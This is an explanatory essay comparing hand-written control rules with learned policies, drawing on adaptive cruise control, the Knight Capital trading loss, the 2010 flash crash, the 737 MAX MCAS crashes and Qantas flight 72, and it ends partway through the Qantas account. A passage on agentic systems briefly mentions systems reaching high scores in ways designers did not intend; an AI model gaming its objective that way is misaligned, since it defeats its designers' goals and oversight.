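# Are hand-written rules safer than learned policies?

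## What separates a hand-written strategy from a learned policy?

A policy maps each situation a system can detect to the action the system takes next. The term comes from control theory and reinforcement learning, but it also applies to a thermostat, a trading program or an autopilot. Engineers can write the policy themselves as explicit rules or code, which gives a hand-written strategy. Or they can have a computer produce it by training on data, reward or examples, which gives a learned policy. A learned policy is usually a neural network, a large formula whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Whether hand-written strategies are safer, as many people assume, depends on how the two differ and on what "safer" means.

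### One task, two policies

Keeping a distance from the car ahead is a small enough task to show both a hand-written strategy and a learned policy in full. Adaptive cruise control does this in ordinary cars, and its outer layer is an if-then rule. If the sensors detect a vehicle ahead, the controller regulates the gap; otherwise it holds the speed the driver set. The target gap grows with speed because it is based on a travel time, called the "headway", which *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) puts at about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds.

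Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis (2026), in *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees*, start from the standard formula for the gap-keeping part:

u = p(s − r − hv) + q(w − v)

Here u is the acceleration that the controller commands, s the distance from the rear of one car to the rear of the next, r the spacing at standstill, h the headway, v the car's own speed and w the speed of the car ahead. The constants p and q set how strongly the car reacts to an error in spacing and to a difference in speed. Suppose r is 7 metres, h is 2 seconds, p is 0.1 and q is 0.5. A car travelling at 20 metres per second should keep a spacing of 47 metres. If its spacing is 42 metres and the car ahead is travelling at 18 metres per second, the formula gives −0.5 for the spacing error and −1.0 for the speed difference, so the car brakes at 1.5 m/s².

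Theodosis and colleagues proved that, for suitable constants, cars that start far enough apart never collide and never roll backwards. The proof assumes that the car delivers the commanded acceleration at once. With the constants above, "far enough" means the full 47 metres, so the car in the example is outside the region that the proof covers. Many such starts end harmlessly, but the theorem doesn't rule out a crash. The formula also doesn't limit speed or acceleration, which is why the three researchers went on to design a modified version. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) reports differences among five hand-written rules for this task in simulation. The three with an enforced minimum gap had no collisions, while the two without one collided in 2 of 60 sequences.

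*Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a small neural network to set the car's acceleration. Its inputs are the car's speed, the gap and the relative speed, nearly the same quantities as in the formula. Each of thirty hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum, or zero if it is negative. A final unit combines the thirty results and converts the total to an acceleration between −3 and +3 m/s². With the usual constant term in each unit, the network has 151 adjustable numbers, compared with four in the formula.

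Zhu and colleagues wrote a reward that scores every tenth of a second of driving, and a training algorithm used it to set those 151 weights. The reward includes a penalty when the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) drops below seven seconds, a bonus for an efficient headway, and a penalty for jerky acceleration. The three terms count equally. The algorithm ran the network through 938 recorded car-following events sixty times, adjusting the weights to raise the long-run score. When the network was simulated driving behind recorded lead cars, the time to collision fell below five seconds in about 8% of events, compared with nearly 35% for the human drivers in the same recordings. These results compare the network with human drivers, so they don't show whether it is safer than a written rule.

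Training found the mapping, but the researchers still made choices that matter for safety. They set the headway bonus to peak at around 1.3 seconds because that was typical of drivers on a Californian freeway in April 2005. According to several American driver-training programmes, following at less than 2 seconds is hard to do safely, and the German recommendation is 1.8 seconds. The researchers also set the cap of 3 m/s², which limits hard braking as much as hard acceleration.

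### Author and form

The two controllers differ in how the mapping was chosen and how the car's computer stores it. People chose the hand-written mapping, which is stored as a readable formula. Training produced the learned one, which is stored as a set of weights. In everyday talk about "rules" and "AI", people conflate these two differences, but either can occur without the other.

*Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Kochenderfer, 2015) sorts design methods by what the designer supplies and what the computer does. In explicit programming, the designer has to anticipate every scenario and supply a complete strategy. In supervised learning, the designer supplies examples of the right action, and an algorithm generalises from them. In optimisation, the designer supplies a space of possible strategies and a measure of performance, and a computer searches that space. Planning adds a model of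 how the world responds, which guides the search. Reinforcement learning needs only the measure of performance, because the system gathers its own experience. Some methods therefore fall between writing a strategy and learning one. For example, the central table in ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, is an optimised policy that a computer worked out from a model and a cost function that people wrote.

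Recent work on car-following shows that a formula can look hand-written even when no person wrote it. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, ran an automated search through more than 10,000 candidate algebraic structures, using 4.8 million observations of human driving. The search found a formula with two terms, the main one a curve that responds steeply to small differences in speed and flattens out for large ones. Anyone with school mathematics can read the formula, but in a test on drivers held out of the search, it accounted for only about 16% of the variation in acceleration over the next second. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data*, gave the same problem to a language-model agent, with the classical formulas as reference material. They derived explicit stability conditions from the law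 it found, the same kind of analysis that Theodosis and colleagues carried out on a hand-written rule. Both formulas describe how people drive and are not controllers on the market, but a controller could use an equation of the same form.

Language models can also produce whole control programs. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) used them to refine Python programs that play Atari games. *Code to Control* (2026) describes a method that generates such programs from interaction and reward.

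| Example | What chose the mapping | What people wrote | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-headway cruise control | People | The formula and its constants | Readable formula |
| ACAS X | An optimiser | A model and a cost function | Table |
| Network of Zhu and colleagues | Training | The reward, the network's layout, the cap on output | Weights |
| Formula of Abassi and colleagues | Automated search over data | The building blocks and the scoring method | Readable formula |
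| Game programs of Kuang and colleagues | A language model working from feedback | The set-up and the kind of feedback | Readable code |

Most real systems fall into several rows, so it makes sense to ask of each component separately whether it is rule-based. Even a formula from the human-written row often has constants that came from data. When Abassi and colleagues fitted one of the best-known of these formulas, the Intelligent Driver Model, to their recordings, three of its five constants ended up at the limits of what is physically plausible. They took this as a sign that the formula's structure, which researchers had fixed in advance, did not suit the data. Zhu and colleagues' network has a hand-written limit built into its last layer. In robotics, *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a system that turns machine-generated programs into behaviour trees, which are branching structures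 of conditions and actions that constrain what the robot can execute.

Legislators have also had trouble drawing the line. Under the European Commission's text of *Recital 12*, the European Union's AI Act is not meant to cover systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) nevertheless count early medical expert systems as AI, because the software draws its own inferences from the rules that human specialists supplied. They exclude a chess program that searches through moves with a hand-made scoring function, classing it as a "classical heuristic". Amendments that took effect in July 2026, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left the definition unchanged. They also kept a distinction between trained and untrained systems within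 the high-risk category, where the data-quality duties apply only to testing data if the developer trains no model.

### What the designers leave open

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) defines underspecification as the degree to which a system can reach a goal that its designers or operators provide "without a concrete specification of how the goal is to be accomplished". The headway formula has almost none. The trained network has a good deal, because the reward expresses the goal and training determines how to reach it. An optimised table also has some, so underspecification is not unique to machine learning.

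In their account, four characteristics raise a system's agency, especially in combination: underspecification, directness of impact (no person stands between the system's output and the world), goal-directedness, and long-term planning. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but have no agency in this sense, because they carry out set actions in a confined place. The car-following network is a mixed case. It acts directly and towards a measurable goal, but its training discounted future reward by 1% per tenth of a second, which gives it an effective horizon of about ten seconds.

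Agency can lead to harm because it widens the range of possible solutions. When designers do not specify how to do a task, the computer may find better methods than people would have thought of, but it may also find harmful ones that nobody thought to forbid. Chan and colleagues expect several distinctive harms from this: slow damage spread across a whole society, a drift of collective decisions away from human control or into the hands of a few companies, and high scores achieved in ways the designers did not want. Much of this was a forecast when they wrote it. One example they give of slow, widespread harm is a rent-setting algorithm that may have helped push up American rents, and they grant that many such harms involve no algorithm trained to act over long periods.

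Chan and colleagues also treat agency as "distinct from mistakes or bugs". That is reasonable for their purpose, since they want to identify harms that arise even when the software works as its developers built it, but it leaves out the harms that faults cause. A tightly specified system has little room to find an unforeseen route to its goal, but its specification can still be wrong, and its code can depart from the specification. So even if everything they claim about underspecification is true, we still don't know whether specified systems do less harm overall.

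### What "safer" means

To settle that, one needs a measure that counts both kinds of trouble. The natural one is expected harm over a given amount of use. For each way in which a system can fail, let f be how often the failure happens, c the harm it does at once, d the further harm per minute while it continues, n the minutes until someone notices, and m the minutes from then until people have stopped or repaired the system. Expected harm is the sum, over all the ways of failing, of

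f × (c + d × (n + m))

Nearly all the harm from a car crash is in c, while the harm from a faulty payment system may all be in d, n and m. One payment system might fail once a year, losing £1,000 a minute for two hours before anyone stops it. Another might fail every month and lose money at the same rate, but trip an alarm and halt within five minutes. Counting failures alone would favour the first system, even though it loses £120,000 a year and the second loses up to £60,000.

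The measure is an average, so it can hide a small chance of catastrophe, and it is only a fair comparison between systems that do the same job in the same conditions. Its terms are also hard to observe. The car-following simulations produce collision counts or near-miss rates, which are relevant to f, but they don't show how quickly anyone would notice a bad controller on the road or withdraw it.

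### Four reasons for trusting written rules

The most common argument for hand-written rules is that people can read them. An engineer can see at a glance that, with the constants used earlier, each missing metre of gap adds a tenth of a metre per second squared of braking. The network's 151 numbers can't be read this way. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes neural policies as "often difficult for humans to understand, verify, and debug". It proposes machine-generated code as the remedy, so its argument applies to any policy written as code, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Readability reduces expected harm only if it helps people find faults they would otherwise have missed or fix faults sooner.

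Another argument is that written rules have bounded effects, because code can issue only the commands that somebody put into it, so its programmers know the worst it can do. The cases that test this claim about severity are those in which each command was permissible but the system issued it at the wrong moment, or many thousands of times.

People who call hand-written rules predictable must mean that a person can foresee what a rule will do in a situation nobody has tried. They can't just mean repeatability, because a trained network with frozen weights also returns the same output for the same input every time. If rules are predictable in this sense, designers should be able to prevent more failures, and operators should notice sooner when something has gone wrong.

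Finally, people can check written rules against a specification, by test or by mathematical proof. Kuang and colleagues list formal verification as an advantage of explicit code, and the no-collision theorem for cruise control is a small example. How much checking lowers the failure rate depends on how much of the danger falls within the proof's assumptions. The cruise-control proof, for instance, doesn't cover a car when another driver cuts in front of it at 42 metres.

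## What happened at Knight Capital, and what does it prove?

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its order-routing software spent 45 minutes buying and selling shares that no customer had asked for. Knight, a stockbroker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fault was in Knight's own explicit code, so the case is a good test of the argument that written rules have bounded effects.

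Most of what the public knows about that morning comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. Its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), sets out which rules Knight broke. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### How a retired feature became active again

Knight's router, SMARS, split customers' orders, which brokers call "parent" orders, into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg counted the shares traded as it sent child orders, and stopped when the count reached the size of the parent order. For a parent order of 500 shares, it would have stopped once five child orders of 100 shares had been filled.

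Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's sequence so that another application could use it. This left Power Peg without a working count, so nothing would make it stop, but the programmers didn't retest it. The router now had a latent fault, a defect that does no harm until some condition triggers it.

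Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange set up a scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new router code for the scheme and meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) adds that the deployment script failed silently, though the SEC order does not mention this. A "yes" now selected the new code on seven servers but still selected Power Peg on the eighth.

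Knight's systems produced a warning before any harm occurred. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal program sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

After the market opened at 9:30, flagged orders reached the eighth server, and Power Peg began sending child orders. It kept sending them after the customers' orders had been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled, but that information never reached the router. The 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. The trades covered more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

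Senior staff noticed at the open that large positions were building up in an internal account, the 33 Account. Because the account held positions from several sources, they couldn't quickly identify the source of the new ones. The router went on trading while engineers looked for the cause. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The flag then selected Power Peg on those servers too, so more parent orders set off the same fault. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay by a web-operations engineer, argues that this was an ordinary response, since engineers often go back to the last working version when they see trouble after a release.

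By the time the router stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have and would need to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they would have otherwise. Knight lost about three-quarters of its market value in two days, according to *Software is infrastructure*, and needed emergency capital. It merged with another trading firm the following year.

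### What an automatic limit would have saved

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. In the formula for expected harm, the immediate damage c was close to zero, and nearly all the harm came from d, the damage per minute, multiplied by how long the fault lasted. Most of that time was m, the time between noticing the trouble and stopping it.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account's gross position (long and short positions added together), but going over the limit didn't stop any trading. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had gone through. It gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. At busy times its figures were late and inaccurate.

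The final positions add up to $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly over the 2,700 seconds, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and the account passed its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. The pace was probably slower at first, because the attempted repair spread the fault to more servers. But if every affected server traded at the same rate, one server alone would have traded at no less than an eighth of the average pace, and the account would still have passed the limit within seven seconds.

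Under the same assumption, we can roughly estimate how much stopping earlier would have saved. The table also assumes that the loss was always about 7% of the position.

| Point at which trading stops | Time from the open | Gross position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 33 Account's limit | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $140,000 |
| A limit fifty times higher | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
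| A person halts the router after five minutes | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

These figures are approximate, because some orders already at the exchanges would have gone through after a stop. A $2 million cut-off might also have interrupted legitimate business on ordinary days, but even one fifty times higher would have avoided more than 98% of the loss. Knight knew how to build such a cut-off, since certain strategies in one of its trading groups already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

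The 2013 essay argues against this kind of reasoning in accident reports. It says that listing what people should have done doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time, and that knowing how bad the outcome was makes earlier decisions look worse than they were. It also argues that the SEC's test of whether controls were "reasonably designed" depends on the result, since Knight's controls would have looked adequate the day before. This is a good reason not to read the order as an explanation of how Knight's engineers thought. The calculation above supports only the narrower claim that an automatic stop would have reduced the loss, whatever anyone was thinking.

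The SEC had set a standard before the failure, when it adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous and duplicate orders, as well as orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold. Knight reviewed its controls before the rule took effect in July 2011 and concluded that it complied. The reviewers had mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

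Three months later Knight had a smaller accident. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate price quotes when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the 2012 loss, in the agency's first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. An official said at the time that brokers should ask of each component "what safety nets are in place to limit the harm it could cause".

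### The rule, the deployment and the missing limits

The causes were in three parts of the system, and only one of them was in the trading rule itself.

| Part | What was wrong | Since when | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading rule | Power Peg no longer counted the shares it had traded | 2005 | A retest after programmers moved the count |
| Deployment | One server kept the old code after the flag had changed its meaning | Late July 2012 | A second person checking the servers, or someone reading the e-mails |
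| Limits | Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or halted trading at a set position | Before the 2012 release | A review that asked what a faulty router could do |

The fault in the rule and the fault in the deployment would each have been fairly harmless alone. If the count had worked, the eighth server would have handled the orders with an outdated feature and then stopped. If the deployment had been complete, Power Peg would no longer have been there to run. The missing limits didn't cause any wrong orders, but they are why a software fault became a loss large enough to threaten the company. Unlike retesting and checking, limits can work even when nobody knows which fault to look for.

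*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) classes Knight among accidents that were primarily deployment failures rather than modelling failures. That fits most of the evidence, but it leaves out the mistake of 2005, a coding error in the rule itself. The specification correctly required Power Peg to stop when the parent order was full, but after 2005 the code no longer did this.

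The case raises problems for several of the usual reasons for trusting written rules. Power Peg was as readable as any other code, but nobody had a reason to read it because they believed the feature was out of use. Reading its code might not have been enough anyway. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a study of coding agents that uses Knight as a historical example, notes that the failure spanned two features and seven years, so anyone trying to understand it had to examine both the code and the state of the servers that the new program had inherited.

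The Knight case most weakens the claim that hand-written rules have bounded effects. The router could send only the kinds of order its programmers had provided for, and an order for about 100 shares is ordinary. Knight also capped how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but the cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The type and size of the orders didn't limit the damage, because nothing limited the number of orders. Limiting what each command can do limits total harm only if something also limits how many commands the system can issue.

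### Could a learned system have failed in the same way?

The failure at Knight Capital doesn't count only against explicit code, because learned policies also run on software that people write, install and change. In either case, programmers may have to maintain the code for years, its parts can depend on one another in ways that people forget, and a single flag can switch on behaviour that nobody wants.

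Suppose Knight had used a trained network to choose the size and timing of each child order. The network would have needed as input the number of shares still to be traded, which ordinary code would have supplied. If programmers had moved that code in 2005 and left the input stuck at the full size of the order, the network would probably have kept ordering shares too. A technician could also have left an old set of weights on one of the eight servers. Without automatic limits, the losses would have mounted in the same way.

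*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes a similar case. A company changes its product numbers and gives its model both the old and the new ones as inputs. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills them in, and the model's predictions go wrong. Power Peg failed in much the same way when it lost its count. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature machine-learning system may consist of at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest connecting that code to everything else. They cite Knight as a warning to people who build such systems.

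They also identify an advantage of explicit code. Standard programming tools can trace which parts of a program depend on which others, but tools that do the same for a model's input data are far less common. A firm that looks for forgotten dependencies is therefore more likely to find them in code. Knight did not benefit from this advantage because it had no procedure for looking.

Deployment faults have affected a large learned system. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how infrastructure faults degraded the answers of its language model, Claude, in August and September 2025. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests to one version of the model. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst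 hour, on 31 August.

A workaround had been hiding another of the three faults. Anthropic's engineers added it in December 2024, after finding that their software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. The following August they rewrote that part of the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. Without it, the step that quickly picks out the most likely words sometimes returned completely wrong results, because of a separate fault. As at Knight, a change to one piece of code exposed an old defect in another.

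Anthropic deployed a fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September, 30 days after they began. That was much longer than Knight took, although the harm per minute was presumably far smaller. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and users' complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. At Knight, the correct result was easy to state, because the shares traded for a customer should not exceed the shares ordered, and a short piece of code could have checked that. The check would have worked just as well on a trained router, because it depended on the task rather than on how the policy was chosen.

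Two of Knight's three groups of causes, the deployment and the missing limits, could occur with either kind of policy. The third, the lost count, was a fault in hand-written code, but the code that feeds learned systems can have a very similar fault. The case is therefore weak evidence that explicit rules are more dangerous than learned ones, but much stronger evidence that explicit rules alone do not make an automated trading system safe.

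### A rule that worked as written: the flash crash of 2010

Knight's code departed from its specification. Two years earlier, a trading program had contributed to a much larger disturbance while following its rule correctly.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered most of the loss within minutes, an event known as the "flash crash". Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote at length from the joint report on it by the SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a large mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The company used an automated program whose rule fits on one line:

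contracts to sell per minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

According to the joint report, the program applied this rule "without regard to price or time". If trading doubled, the program sold twice as fast, even if prices were collapsing. Volume is a sensible guide to how much a market can absorb in calm conditions, but not when traders are quickly passing the same contracts around. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined net holdings of the short-term intermediaries in this market never exceeded 6,000 contracts over the four days they studied. These intermediaries could trade a great deal, but they weren't going to hold anything close to 75,000 contracts.

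In thirteen minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, had another hand-written rule, which automatically halted trading when a chain of triggered sales threatened to move the price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent. The rule took effect at that moment and paused the market for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the sell program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

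The pause applied only to the futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 individual shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

How much of the crash the sell program caused is still in dispute. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the data vendor Nanex argued the program never placed orders that would execute immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind. Kirilenko and colleagues themselves found that the fastest automated traders adjusted their holdings to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011) concludes that separately managed systems caused the crash by interacting in ways none of their owners had foreseen, and that software bugs were not the cause.

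If that is right, a test of the sell program against its specification would have found nothing wrong, because the specification left out the price. Making the rule more readable wouldn't have helped much either. Anyone could see that it ignored price, but predicting the result also required knowing how hundreds of other traders and programs would respond that afternoon. Both cases do support automatic limits. The fall in the E-mini ended after the exchange's automatic limit paused trading for five seconds. Knight's router had no such limit and ran for 45 minutes.

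### What one case can say about rates

Knight's loss proves that readable rules can ruin a company in a morning, even when each rule permits only ordinary actions. One accident can't establish whether such rules fail more or less often than learned ones, because that comparison requires counting both the failures and the opportunities to fail for each kind.

Srivastava and Sah try to estimate a failure rate from Knight alone. They write expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that a failure leads to harm, times the average size of the harm. They use $440 million for the loss, 0.9 for the chance of harm, and an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million for the size of the harm. Since 440 ÷ (0.9 × 500) is about 0.98, they infer that each deployment at Knight had a 98% chance of failing.

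The mistake is to treat the loss from one bad day as the average loss over all deployments. The same method would give a failure probability of zero for a release that went smoothly. Knight's router normally carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so it must have worked acceptably on most days, and a 98% chance of failure for every update is hard to believe. The estimates of how much money better oversight or testing would have saved start from the same 98%, so they are unreliable too.

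Even with a proper count of releases, one failure would leave the rate very uncertain. Suppose brokers had made 1,000 comparable releases and exactly one had ended in disaster. The obvious estimate is 1 in 1,000. If failures are independent and equally likely each time, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 180, so the highest rate is more than 200 times the lowest. A learned system with a true failure rate anywhere in that range could be much safer or much more dangerous than the hand-written one, and we couldn't tell which from the data.

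That calculation also assumes that researchers picked the 1,000 releases without knowing how they had turned out, but people study Knight because its loss was so large. The 2013 essay similarly criticizes the SEC order for recording what failed that morning but nothing that Knight's staff did successfully. Few people outside the firm would know about the October 2011 accident if the SEC hadn't investigated the bigger one, and other brokers may have had $7.5 million losses that never became public.

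## What do autopilots and flight-control software show?

Aviation has the exposure figures that the Knight case lacks, because airlines and manufacturers record the number of flights as well as the number of accidents. Most of the software that controls an airliner in flight follows formulas and limits that engineers set in advance. The overall safety record is very good, but 346 people died in two crashes in which the software followed its rule.

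### From a sensor reading to a moving control surface

An autopilot repeatedly measures what the aircraft is doing, compares that with what the pilot has asked for, and moves the controls to reduce the difference. Engineers often split this work between two loops. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) describes an outer loop for quantities that change slowly, such as altitude and speed, and an inner loop for those that change quickly, such as how fast the nose is rising.

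Suppose an airliner is 100 feet below its assigned altitude. The outer loop might ask for 0.02 degrees of nose-up pitch per foot of error, or 2 degrees in all. The inner loop then sets the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose:

e = a(P − p) − bq

Here e is the nose-up elevator angle, P the target pitch set by the outer loop, p the measured pitch, and q the rate at which the nose is rising. The constants a and b are called gains. If a is 0.5, b is 0.4 and the target pitch is 2 degrees, the formula gives 1 degree of elevator for an aircraft flying level. A moment later the pitch may have reached 1 degree, with the nose rising at 1 degree per second. The formula then gives 0.1 degrees, so the elevator is almost back to neutral before the nose reaches its target.

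The same elevator movement has much more effect at high speed in dense air, so one pair of gains won't suit a whole flight. Engineers usually calculate gains for many combinations of speed and altitude and store them in a table. The gains change during the flight, but the flight-control law is fixed because people set every entry in the table before take-off.

### MCAS: the right response to a false reading

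Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push it back down. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, Sumwalt (2019) explained this rule to the US Senate as chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

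MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. If the angle of attack rose above a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. When the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, and a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS.

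Throughout Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it up, and about five seconds later MCAS trimmed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted them again, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each input, though not fully towards the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

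On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, then trimmed it down again after the captain had partly corrected it. The flight data suggest that the crew then disconnected the stabiliser's motor, which disabled MCAS. But the aircraft was still out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, they seem to have reconnected the motor. MCAS trimmed the nose down again, the aircraft dived, and all 157 people on board died.

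In both accidents the MCAS code did what it was written to do. It trimmed the nose down because the sensor reading was above the threshold and the other conditions held. The fault was in the rule, which took one sensor's reading as true, unlike at Knight, where the code had stopped following its rule. However, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concludes that MCAS did not meet Boeing's own design requirements.

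Each MCAS input ended after about ten seconds but, as with the orders from Knight's router, nothing limited how many there could be.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor that might set MCAS off.

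On the real flights, the false reading also set off airspeed and altitude disagreement alerts and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots faced several apparent emergencies at once. Sumwalt told the Senate that the NTSB had concluded Boeing did not adequately consider how these alerts would affect pilots' responses.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. If the stabiliser moves at a steady rate, a pilot who reacts after ten seconds has to undo 2.5 times as much movement as one who reacts after four.

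On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew coped with the same false reading and repeated inputs. They noticed the pattern after several inputs, disconnected the stabiliser's motor, and flew to their destination using manual trim.

MCAS was a readable rule, but the people who needed to know about it had little chance to read it. The House committee found that Boeing removed references to it from the pilots' material. Boeing also presented it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, as a change to the existing speed trim system that would operate only in limited conditions. The trade publication AIN (2020) reports that FAA engineers therefore did not review it in detail and concentrated on features they considered riskier, such as the engines and landing gear.

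The FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, after a 20-month review. By the count in *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, the agency had identified six design issues and one maintenance issue, and three of the design issues concerned MCAS alone. The main changes that the FAA (2020) required were these:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| One sensor could trigger MCAS | The software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree |
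| MCAS could keep repeating its input | It acts once per episode of high angle of attack |
| Repeated inputs could overpower the pilots | Pilots can always counter its total movement with the control column alone |
| Crews might not know a sensor was faulty | A cockpit alert reports disagreement between the sensors |
| Pilots had not practised for this failure | They train for it in a simulator |

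Boeing also rerouted some wiring so that an electrical short could not cause a similar failure, as AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2020) reports. So Boeing fixed a hand-written rule largely by adding more hand-written rules. The sensor comparison alone would probably have prevented both crashes, since the two sensors' readings differed by 20 degrees in one crash and 59 degrees in the other.

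### Qantas 72: three sensors and a gap of 1.2 seconds

Comparing sensors helps only if the rule for comparing them covers the way they fail. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched down, throwing almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

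The A330 had three independent units supplying its angle of attack. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, explains that the flight-control computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of those differed significantly from the other two units, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt well with a single false spike. But unit 1 sent repeated spikes, and when two came 1.2 seconds apart, the second could reach the calculation just as the remembered value expired. The computers then responded to a false angle of attack.

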